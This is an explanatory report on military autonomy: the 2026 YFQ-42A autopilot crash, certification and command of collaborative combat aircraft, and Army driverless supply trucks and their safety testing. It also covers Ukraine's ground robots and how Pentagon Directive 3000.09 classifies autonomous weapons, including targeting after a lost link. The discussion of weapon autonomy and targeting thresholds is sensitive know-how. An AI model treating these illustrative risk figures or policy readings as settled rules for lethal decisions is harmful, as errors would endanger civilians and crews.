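A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after takeoff from a General Atomics airfield in the California desert. A joint review by the Air Force and the company blamed "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The fault was in the flight software, the part that was supposed to be dependable. The company's president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that this autopilot was a new, high-performance design,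 so the long record of General Atomics' earlier drones was weak evidence of its reliability.

Technical authorities approved the corrected software and flights resumed in May, about six weeks after the crash. That is quick for a fault that destroyed an aircraft. A sensible rule for later updates would be to retest the mission and flight software together whenever the new mission software can request something the flight software has not handled in tests, such as a sharper turn or a launch at a higher speed. The licence fee depends on crews' feedback, which will reward good tactics but is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 5,000 flights.

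### Permission to fly

An American military prototype can make its first flight without a full type certificate like Protector's. Engineers assess it against a handbook of airworthiness criteria that covers both crewed and unmanned aircraft, and an airworthiness authority then clears a particular configuration to fly within stated limits. As tests succeed, the authority can widen the limits on speed, height, manoeuvres and weapons.

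The test pilot is part of the safety case for a crewed prototype, because a pilot who feels an unexpected vibration can slow down and land. Without a pilot on board, the test team relies more on where the aircraft flies. Janes notes that new types normally move to Edwards after their initial airworthiness tests, and Edwards lies under a large area of restricted airspace. The YFQ-44A fired its missile in "secluded airspace" over the Mojave Desert. Keeping other people away protects them even if the software fails completely, as it did in April, when nobody was hurt.

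A test team can also send up a chase aircraft, whose crew watch for other traffic and look for damage or leaks that the sensors miss. A chase crew normally know what the test pilot will do next. With a CCA, they need to know the planned manoeuvres in advance and fly far enough away to stay safe if it makes an unplanned one. That distance makes small leaks harder to see.

Limits on where an aircraft may fly have to allow for a lost link. A jet flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so one that loses contact 30 nautical miles from the edge of a range will leave the range in four minutes if it keeps flying straight towards that edge. The aircraft has to recognise the failure and turn without help before then.

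The usual lost-link actions, such as circling or flying home, work less well beside a fighter in combat. A CCA that turns for home may cross the path of the aircraft behind it, and one that circles is an easy target. A CCA that continues its search but holds fire stays useful, and the Air Force keeps its promise about weapons. However, the fighter pilot must then avoid an aircraft that no longer reports where it is going, so the pilot needs to know its lost-link plan as thoroughly as a human wingman's.

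### Aircraft the Air Force can afford to lose

CCAs are cheaper than crewed fighters, and commanders can send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot. The Air Force has spoken openly about taking more risk with them, but mainly during development. After the April crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter programmes, said the response supported the service's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's commander also spoke of a "risk tolerance" that the service's most senior leaders had accepted.

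Neither officer announced a lower airworthiness standard for aircraft in service. On weapons, General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the CCA tests followed "the same detailed approach used in every other aircraft developmental test program", SOFX reported. The clearest change is that crews now use the aircraft while engineers are still finding its faults.

These aircraft also do not count as disposable under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's usual method of rating hazards. Under that standard, a failure is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expected a CCA to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or very roughly $25 million. Losing one would therefore count as catastrophic even if the crash endangered no one. A senior official can still accept the risk, but has to do so explicitly.

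The more hours an aircraft will fly, the more it is worth spending to make it reliable. Suppose a $25 million CCA is meant to fly 2,000 hours before it retires. If it crashes on average once in 10,000 hours, it has an 18 per cent chance of crashing in that time, an expected loss of about $4.5 million. Making it ten times as reliable cuts the expected loss to about $0.5 million, so the Air Force would break even if it spent about $4 million per aircraft on the improvement. If the aircraft will fly only 200 hours, because it spends most of its life in storage or the enemy soon shoots it down, the same improvement is worth only about $450,000.

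That calculation covers only the financial cost to the owner. A CCA that the Air Force can afford to lose may be flying close to an F-35 with a pilot inside, or over a town on its way to a range. A failure would be as serious for those people as the failure of any other jet of the same size. The Air Force could reasonably accept a less durable engine on a CCA that trains over the sea, but it should hold the software that keeps the CCA clear of the aircraft flying with it to the same standard as for a crewed aircraft.

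### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

In the F-22 and F-35 demonstrations, a pilot directed one MQ-20. Army Recognition says one F-35 pilot may later control several. In a June 2025 Australian trial, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar and command aircraft, controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a third in simulation. The operator was not also flying the Wedgetail, so the trial does not show that a fighter pilot could manage three.

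Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a measure known as fan-out. If an aircraft can work alone for a time *A* after each order, and each order takes the operator a time *B*, one operator can direct at most

*N* = (*A* + *B*) / *B*

aircraft. A fighter pilot also has to fly, navigate and watch for threats, so the table shows the result for a pilot who can spare a third of their attention. The times are illustrative.

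| Phase | Time alone | Time per order | Full-time operator | Fighter pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | 290 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
| Searching | 50 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 aircraft | 2 aircraft |
| Fighting | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 aircraft | 1 aircraft |

The true limits would be lower, because the formula assumes that the aircraft need attention at different times. In a fight, they are likely to need it at the same time, as with the Navy's unmanned vessels, and just when the pilot's own aircraft needs it most.

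Better software lets an aircraft work alone for longer, but does much less to shorten decisions about weapons. A pilot who must approve each shot needs time to look at the evidence and consider whether the target might be friendly. A pilot who spends only two seconds on each decision can direct more aircraft, but the approval means little.

The obvious way to reduce the pilot's workload is to add a second crew member. In the F-15EX, a weapon systems officer sits behind the pilot and can manage the drones. One such officer told TWZ that the jet's large, customisable display made it much easier to combine information than the four old screens of the F-15E. This is one user's opinion, not a measurement of workload, but it supports giving the job to someone who is not also flying. The F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, so their pilots would need simpler tasks, fewer drones or help from a controller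 elsewhere.

### Whether anyone is the pilot in command

Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". An airline captain remains in command while the autopilot flies, so handing the controls to software does not in itself leave a CCA without a commander. But the captain can see what the autopilot is doing and disconnect it, while a fighter pilot directing a CCA from 40 miles away may have only a symbol on a tablet and a menu of tasks.

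The relationship between a fighter pilot and an accompanying autonomous aircraft resembles that between a flight leader and a wingman. The leader tells the wingman where to go and what to attack, while the wingman commands their own aircraft, avoids collisions, and can refuse an order that would cause a crash. Software that replaces the wingman can fly the aircraft but cannot take responsibility for it. If that responsibility passes to the leader by default, the leader becomes answerable for several aircraft without being able to watch any of them closely.

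The MQ-28's missile test in December 2025 suggests a better division of duties. An operator aboard an E-7A took charge of the MQ-28's safety and authorised the shot, while the crew of a Super Hornet fighter found the target and shared its position. In the bomb test a year later, a Boeing employee at a ground station gave the authorisation, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). A company operator is acceptable on a test range, but in war an air force would need one of its own people in that role.

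An air force could therefore keep the role of pilot in command if it assigned the role to one named person at a time and transferred it by a confirmed handover, as NATO requires between Protector's ground stations. A ground operator might hold the role for takeoff, a controller in a Wedgetail for the flight out, and a fighter crew only while they are close enough to need it. Whoever held it would have to know the aircraft's position, condition and lost-link plan, and have the authority to refuse a task. A fighter pilot could still ask any CCA in range to search an area without becoming responsible for keeping it clear of airliners on the way there.

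## Army trucks without drivers

An autonomous truck passes within a few feet of people, walls and ditches as soon as it leaves the depot, whereas an aircraft has empty air around it for most of its flight. The US Army has nevertheless worked on self-driving vehicles since 1999. One strong reason is the threat of roadside bombs, which caused about 46 per cent of American military deaths in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2021, according to a congressional study cited in the U.S. Army's *Autonomous Vehicles*. Supply convoys are especially exposed, and each truck usually carries a driver and an assistant.

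### Following a driven truck

In 2017 the Army set up a demonstration called Expedient Leader Follower, in which soldiers drive the first truck and unmanned trucks follow it. It used the Palletized Load System (PLS), a heavy Oshkosh truck that loads its own cargo. A Maryland company, Robotic Research, supplied the autonomy kits.

Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* (2018) explains how the followers stay on course without needing to see the truck ahead. The lead truck's sensors detect fixed objects along the route, such as a telephone pole or a pothole, and send their positions to the followers. If the leader passed a pole at 1.9 metres and a follower measures 1.8, the follower corrects its course by 10 centimetres. Between landmarks, the follower estimates its position from its own movement, so it can work without GPS, which an enemy can jam.

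Alberto Lacaze, the company's president, said that this estimate drifts by about 10 centimetres in 100 metres, and that one landmark per mile would be enough in most areas. With that drift, a truck would be about 1.6 metres off course after a mile. But Lacaze also said in GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* that followers should stay within one tyre width of the leader's tracks, for example on a road that soldiers have cleared of mines. The tyres are about 40 centimetres wide, so keeping the trucks that close would take a landmark roughly every 400 metres.

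The Army sent 30 trucks to Fort Polk, Louisiana, in September 2019 and began delivering another 30 to Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in January 2020 (Tressel, 2020, *Ft. Sill to test Leader Follower vehicles being delivered this month*). By 2021 the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk had 60 trucks. Army Times (2021) reported that its soldiers had covered at least 2,000 unmanned miles.

Accounts differ on how many trucks followed each leader. Army Times gives nine as typical, but *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) gives four as the current limit and nine as a goal for the 2030s. Four is the more reliable figure because Johnson commanded the company that was using the trucks.

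### The switch to commercial kits

Johnson and her colleagues expected six truck companies to have the equipment from 2023. Instead, the Army closed the programme that year and paid to turn the vehicles back into ordinary trucks, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). It then looked for commercial technology to fit to its existing trucks.

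Three companies began work on the replacement, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. By February 2025, only Carnegie Robotics and Forterra (formerly Robotic Research) remained. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025) quotes a general who expected the trucks to raise a transport company's sustained deliveries by 50 per cent.

The Army has since chosen Carnegie and wants a unit to have prototypes of the driverless heavy trucks by the middle of fiscal year 2027, around spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. It is still preparing these prototypes nine years after the first demonstration. In May 2026 the Army invited Carnegie to propose terms for a ten-year production contract. Army Contracting Command's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)*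 (2026) lists three ways of driving: in formation, along a pre-planned route, or by a soldier's remote control.

### The licence and the truck commander

Army drivers need a licence for the type of truck they drive, and a convoy commander relies on those licences. An account published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a convoy in which the soldiers in one truck changed drivers at a fuel stop without telling the convoy commander. The new driver had no licence for that truck and little experience with it.

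In an unmanned follower truck, software does the driver's job. *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022) reports that the leader-follower team updated its software every 90 days. A truck running an unapproved version would be much like one with an unlicensed driver, except that the convoy commander could not tell by looking into the cab. Checking the software version before departure would be the closest equivalent to checking a licence.

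A crewed truck also has a commander, normally the senior soldier in the cab, who supervises the driver. When the following trucks have no crew, the lead truck's commander does that job for as many as five trucks, some of them out of sight. HigherGov's *Robotics and Applique Systems*, a summary of an Army budget request, describes convoy commanders adjusting the level of automation to suit the mission. That gives them some of the authority that should come with the responsibility. A commander who distrusts the software on a crowded road can put drivers back in the cabs if the convoy has enough drivers with it.

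If a bomb disables the lead truck, any other truck with the kit can become the leader, but a soldier in that truck has to authorise the change. A convoy with soldiers only in the first truck could therefore lose its commander in an explosion and have no one in another truck to authorise a new leader.

### The safety release

Before soldiers train with, use or maintain new equipment, the Army Test and Evaluation Command must issue a safety release. The release states that the system is safe for "typical troops", so equipment that is safe only when its designers use it should not pass. If a unit will keep the equipment after a trial, the command issues a safety confirmation instead, according to *Safety Verification*, an archived page that quotes the Army's regulations.

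The definition concerns the soldiers who handle the equipment. When no one is aboard a truck, the people most at risk are often outside it, including villagers unaware of the programme. Testers can consider them too, but a judgment about typical troops does not determine how well the truck must detect a child.

In a presentation, Lacaze (2017) said the programme's biggest challenge was getting safety approval for trucks with nobody aboard. A year later he said that, to his knowledge, the testers would be rating a fully autonomous vehicle with an empty cab for the first time. He placed the truck at Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale of automation. That level was too high, because a Level 5 vehicle can drive itself wherever a person could, and these trucks depended on a leader to choose the route.

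### A traffic light on the route

The convoy in the DVIDS account later came to a traffic light. The lead truck apparently went through as the light turned yellow, and the driver of the next truck stopped. An unmanned follower would have kept following its leader. Army Times reported that in 2021 the leader-follower trucks could not stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own, so soldiers could not take them onto civilian roads.

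Software that recognises a red light solves only part of this problem. If it stops the second truck, the convoy splits, and the trucks behind the light have no leader in view. They can still follow the leader's recorded track, but must deal with the traffic that has moved in between. Police or soldiers could hold the junction open for the whole convoy, as they sometimes do for crewed convoys, though this requires people and reveals the route.

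Soldiers did take a later version onto Saudi highways during an exercise in May 2024. Black (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024*, quotes a sergeant who called it an "assisted driving vehicle", which the driver could operate manually or in a robotic mode. Exterior lights showed the mode: blue for manual driving, steady amber for awaiting a command, and flashing amber for carrying out robotic commands. The lights help soldiers who have learned the code, but a Saudi motorist would probably take flashing amber for an ordinary hazard warning, which would still give the motorist a reason to keep back.

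### When the safety driver can leave

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), by the research organisation RAND, compares three kinds of convoy with current practice. RAND recommended putting a safety driver in every follower truck as an intermediate step. The safety driver sits at the controls while the software drives, and the driver takes over if the software fails.

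| Type of convoy | Who drives | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A soldier in the driver's seat of each follower monitors the software | 28% |
| Partially unmanned | Soldiers drive the lead truck, and the followers are empty | 37% |
| Fully autonomous | No soldiers in any of the automated trucks | 78% |

Removing the last soldier from each follower truck is the hardest step to approve, yet it adds only 9 percentage points to the reduction. The reduction is much larger in the Army's example, where a 20-truck convoy needs two soldiers instead of 40, but that example includes only drivers and their assistants. Real convoys also include gunners, ambulances and recovery vehicles. Until the software is very reliable, RAND's compromise looks sensible, since it provides three-quarters of the benefit of empty followers and keeps someone in each truck who can get it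 moving again.

The Army is following a similar sequence in trials of commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that people at Fort Benning first drive the vehicles to map the routes, which avoid the airfield and ammunition stores. The software then drives with a safety driver aboard, and finally without one. Charles Auer, who runs the Fort Benning trial, promised "rigorous testing" before the safety driver leaves, but did not say how many miles or how few interventions would be enough.

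Lacaze complained to GPS World that government testers wanted hundreds of thousands of miles of driving after each change to the software. There is some statistical basis for the demand. Even if the first 2,000 unmanned miles had passed without a serious failure, testers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 670 miles. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 miles with the same confidence would take 300,000 miles without a serious failure. Sixty trucks could drive that far in 90 days at about 56 miles a day each, but by then the next software update would be due.

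Mileage is also a crude measure, because 1,000 miles on an empty range road may not include one pedestrian. Testers would learn more by staging rare events, such as a dummy falling into the road or a cloud of dust hiding a stopped truck, and by working out what would have happened each time if the safety driver had not intervened. They could then stop using safety drivers on one type of road at a time. The test command is speeding up its safety releases for experiments, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. Faster releases make sense for a trial on a closed range with safety drivers aboard, but much less sense for trucks with nobody aboard on a public road.

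### Obstacles a second away

Proving that an unmanned vehicle is at least as safe as a crewed one is harder on land than at sea, partly because there is less time to react. A truck at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres a second, so it reaches someone who steps out 20 metres ahead in a second and a half. A remote operator with a normal reaction time of about a second and a half, plus half a second of delay on the link, would not brake until the truck had gone 27 metres. Remote control can therefore help a truck that has already stopped, but it cannot replace a driver on board for emergency braking.

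The surroundings can also change overnight. Bernard Theisen, who led the Army's ground robotics division, told GPS World that his engineers had to assume "no comms, no prior data, and no infrastructure". A bridge on the map may be gone, and rubble may block a road that was clear the day before. The truck has to stop for a rock but drive through tall grass, while allowing for the possibility that a child is standing in the grass.

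A good crew notices things that no traffic rule mentions, such as freshly dug earth or loose rubbish that might hide a bomb. This skill arguably matters less for a truck with no one aboard, because a blast would kill nobody in the cab, but the wreck can still block the road for the soldiers behind it.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Unlike a merchant ship, a truck that stops on a narrow road under fire blocks every vehicle behind it, leaving a row of stationary targets for the attacker. The software may therefore kill someone by failing to stop, or trap the convoy by stopping for a harmless shadow.

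The table shows how often unnecessary stops would interrupt a convoy with nine unmanned followers on a 50-mile route. The stopping rates are illustrative.

| Distance each truck drives per unnecessary stop | Average stops per trip | Chance of a trip with none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 miles | 0.45 | 64% |
| 10,000 miles | 0.045 | 96% |

A safety driver would recognise the shadow and drive on within seconds. If the follower's cab is empty, a soldier in the lead truck has to look through its cameras and move it by remote control, or walk back to it.

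Robotic Research worked on what it called "safe harbor" functions, which determine what a truck does if someone attacks the convoy or its sensors fail. The truck might follow the leader's track to a meeting point, pull off the road to let the others pass, or stop. Crews generally train to drive out of an ambush if they can, so the first option is closest to existing practice. But a truck that keeps moving with damaged sensors may run over people fleeing the attack. Pulling off the road is also dangerous if the verge is mined.

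The convoy commander should have to choose the response for each stretch of road, since stopping may be right in a friendly town and wrong in a gorge ten miles later. If the trucks reliably brake for people, an enemy can also easily halt them by sending someone to stand in the road. Crewed convoys have the same problem, but a driver can judge whether the person looks lost, frightened or armed.

### Ukraine's shorter journeys

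Ukraine uses unmanned ground vehicles mostly on the last few kilometres to the front, where aerial drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive trucks and ambulances. Soldiers send small robots over that stretch with ammunition, food and water, and use some of them to bring back the wounded. Operators steer most of them by remote control.

In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported that one of its robots had rescued a soldier who had spent 33 days wounded behind Russian lines. Six earlier attempts had failed. The successful robot travelled 64 kilometres in about six hours, including 37 kilometres on a wheel damaged by a mine.

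No peacetime authority would approve an ambulance with that record, but the soldier had no better way out. Under a rule that compares an unmanned vehicle with a crewed one, the result is very different when the crewed vehicle would probably not survive the trip. Ukraine's defence ministry approves models for service, but brigades also get robots directly from manufacturers and volunteers, and many of the faults are found in combat. The brigades have largely skipped the long trials with a safety driver, and many of the robots have no seat for one. Few civilians remain near the front line, and a slow robot the size of a quad bike endangers them much less than a loaded PLS truck, which weighs nearly 40 tonnes.

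The losses that Ukraine accepts would be hard to sustain for bulk supply. If a robot has a one-in-three chance of being destroyed on each trip, it completes two deliveries on average before it is lost. At 200 kilograms each, it would take 75 deliveries to match one PLS load of about 15 tonnes, and about 37 robots would be lost. Such losses may be worth accepting to deliver ammunition that keeps a trench from falling, but not to supply a brigade with fuel.

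A robot sent to collect a casualty carries no one on the way out, but its passenger on the way back may be unconscious and unable to steer, climb out or call for help. Losing the link on the outward trip would mean losing only the machine, while on the return it could lead to the passenger's death. Commanders can therefore reasonably accept a much higher chance of failure on the outward trip, and the robot needs a separate lost-link plan for the return.

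In August the US Army announced that it was also buying prototypes of small robots for resupply and casualty evacuation, four from each supplier, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Nieberg reports Forterra's claim that its systems have helped with dozens of evacuations in Ukraine, though that figure does not show how many attempts failed.

American forces have also taken wartime shortcuts. Lacaze told Breaking Defense that in 2008 Robotic Research and General Dynamics had fielded a vehicle that could lead convoys with nobody aboard, and that autonomous vehicles had cleared roads in Afghanistan. An urgent special operations programme bypassed the usual testing. The engineers later used this experience on the supply trucks, but the wartime approval did not cover the trucks, which had to begin their own safety tests in 2019.

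## Human judgment over weapons on unmanned systems

An unmanned supply truck needs permission to drive itself. If an army mounts a gun on it, the gun needs separate permission, because software proven able to follow a road may still be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer.

A vessel may be permitted to navigate autonomously but not to fire autonomously, or the reverse. A vessel that navigates by itself may carry missiles that only an officer can release. Many warships steered by their crews carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

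The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers armed platforms with or without a crew. It does not cover mines or unarmed platforms, however independently those platforms navigate.

### The text in force

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

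*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no reliable public report shows that the Pentagon had issued the update by early December. It may have done so without an announcement. The January 2023 text is the latest version known to be in force.

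The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the order came during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

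### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The category also covers operator-supervised systems, which select their own targets but let a person stop an attack. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
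|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A missile that homes on a frigate an officer has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles as a sailor watches |
| Autonomous without supervision | The system | A boat that hunts for enemy ships while out of contact |

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) compares these categories with the popular terms "in the loop", where a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop", where a person can only interrupt an attack.

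An operator may select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as one, but a model of ship or tank does not. A weapon ordered to attack "those three patrol boats" can therefore remain semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack "any patrol boat of that class" is autonomous.

The categories also depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A boat whose software could choose targets still counts as semi-autonomous if nobody intends to use it that way. To stop commanders from gradually shifting a weapon from one category to another, the directive forbids them to use or modify it in a way that requires senior approval until they have that approval.

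CSIS argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data and picks targets before a missile or drone is involved. Under the present text, software can find and rank targets as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select them. If the operator approves a long list of suggestions without checking them, the software has in effect chosen the targets, but the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous.

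### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Paragraph 1.2.a requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what.

These limits can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose a vessel may attack a certain type of warship in an area that four merchant ships cross every hour, and its software mistakes one merchant ship in 1,000 for a target. If the commander activates it for two hours, the vessel meets 8 merchant ships and has a 0.8 per cent chance of attacking at least one. If the commander leaves it active for two days, the vessel meets 192 and the chance rises to about 17 per cent. The first commander has exercised much more judgment, even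 though the software is equally good in both cases.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't explain what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also criticises the change from "shall" in the 2012 text to "will", since "shall" indicates a legal obligation. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because an officer applying the directive needs to know whether setting a two-day limit is enough. The verb matters less, because the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite whichever verb it uses.

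The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the right amount of judgment differs between a gun shooting at missiles and a boat hunting for ships. Allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. British doctrine also refers to "meaningful human control", which goes somewhat further.

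### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Operators need a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

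Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When developers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work. A new "operating state" needs its own tests. For an armed vessel, "link lost after a target is approved" could be one of these states, and tests run only with a working link would not cover it. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

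Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the decision on fielding.

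| Weapon system | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or platforms with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, by striking equipment | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels by striking equipment | Exempt |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | Exempt |
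| Other autonomous weapons | Required |

The exemption for defending an unmanned vessel is worded more broadly than the one for defending a crewed ship. The crewed ship's weapon must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the unmanned vessel's exemption has no such condition. A crew has a stronger claim to protection than an empty boat, so the broader exemption would make more sense for the crewed ship.

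The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The Pentagon may have built nothing that needed it, or the exemptions may have covered nearly everything it built. The statement is too old to show how the Pentagon has handled the unmanned vessels of 2026.

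### A lost link after approval

Suppose an unmanned vessel carrying anti-ship missiles is 40 miles ahead of a destroyer in wartime. An officer on the destroyer studies the vessel's sensor data, identifies an enemy frigate and approves an attack. The link then fails because the enemy has jammed it or sunk the destroyer.

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which it says does not mean "never engaging targets". The most relevant provision, in paragraph 1.2.a, requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its commander's intended limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

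| What happens after the link fails | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile already in flight homes on the approved frigate | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| The vessel looks for a similar frigate and attacks it | Autonomous | Required |
| The vessel fires at something attacking it | Autonomous, and no longer supervised in practice | Probably required if designers intended it to fire without a link |

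#### A missile on its way to the frigate

Losing the link changes little once the missile is in flight, because the officer has already chosen the frigate and the directive explicitly treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. Such a missile searches a limited area when its seeker switches on, so the people who launch it must use tactics that make it likely only the chosen target is in that area. The same is true of a missile launched from a crewed ship.

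If the vessel has approval but has not yet fired, the age of the approval matters. A frigate making 20 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 9 square nautical miles after five minutes, and 314 square nautical miles after half an hour. If the vessel has tracked the frigate continuously, its target may still be the ship the officer chose. If it has lost track, it should hold fire, because it needs new input that it cannot get. The safest design would attach an expiry time to every approval, so that the vessel does not have to work out whether the officer would still agree.

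#### A similar ship

Suppose the frigate sails out of sensor range and the unmanned vessel then finds another of the same class. The officer selected only the first frigate, so the approval does not cover the second. An unmanned vessel that is allowed to attack the second frigate without new approval is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior reviews, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

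The distinction matters in practice. Shipyards export frigates, so a second ship of the same class may belong to a neutral navy. It may also be surrendering, or picking up survivors from a wreck. The officer assessed only the first ship and so did not consider any of these possibilities.

#### The vessel's own defence

An unmanned vessel might use the exemption for defending deployed vessels, but only if its weapon is operator-supervised. The directive defines such a weapon as one designed to let operators step in before it does unacceptable damage. Letting a vessel keep the exemption when jamming blocks its stop command would defeat the purpose of supervision, although the definition can be read to allow this because the vessel was built with the command. A vessel designed to keep firing after it loses contact has an unsupervised mode, and the Pentagon should review that mode as unsupervised.

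The exemption also covers only equipment as a target. An incoming missile or drone clearly qualifies. A crewed fast boat is a harder case, because destroying it would probably kill the people aboard. In peacetime, they might be curious fishermen, or sailors who intend to tow the unmanned vessel away, as the Iranians did in 2022. A destroyer's captain who fires on an approaching boat may be saving 300 lives, but an unmanned vessel has no crew to protect. It would be better for the unmanned vessel to flee, jam the attacker's sensors or erase its own data, and to fire autonomously only at objects that cannot have people aboard.

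### The firing at RIMPAC

In July 2026 the US Navy held its first live-fire exercise with a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small USV. It took place off Hawaii during the large multinational exercise Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC). The boat targeted the hulk of the former assault ship USS Peleliu, which sank on 17 July along with the former cruiser USS Mobile Bay. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reports that the Navy released footage a week later that included the boat targeting the Peleliu.

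Sarah Weinstein, the first commanding officer of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, confirmed that her division had carried out the firing. She also said the division had provided an unusual view of the Peleliu, so the boat was probably filming too. Her confirmation and the footage identify the target and the unit responsible, but they don't show what the boat fired, whether it hit the hulk or helped to sink it, where the operators sat, or whether a person chose the aim point.

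If an operator selected the Peleliu, the boat was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The event also did not count as "fielding", which the directive defines as operational use and distinguishes from exercises. Whatever the boat fired, the exercise is weak evidence about judgment. The target was a known hulk in a cleared area, so nobody had to distinguish it from a civilian vessel. The missile shots from unmanned aircraft at digital targets did not test identification either.

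The Corsair strikes on Bandar Abbas earlier that month were operational use, but Barrett reports that they targeted a maintenance facility. Planners can select a building days in advance, and it will not move if the link fails, neither of which is true of a ship at sea.

### What the law requires of the commander

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

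These duties bind people, and the directive likewise requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander accused of an unlawful attack cannot use the software as a defence, although its unforeseen behaviour may make fault hard to prove. Separately, the vessel's status matters because, on the usual view, only a warship may carry out the attack.

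In the example, distinction is fairly easy because an enemy frigate is a military objective. Proportionality is harder because the surroundings change. If a ferry is 10 nautical miles from the frigate and each is heading towards the other at 20 knots, they will meet in 15 minutes. If approval to attack expires after five minutes, they will still be more than 6 nautical miles apart when it does. Approval with no time limit could allow an attack on the frigate when the ferry is beside it.

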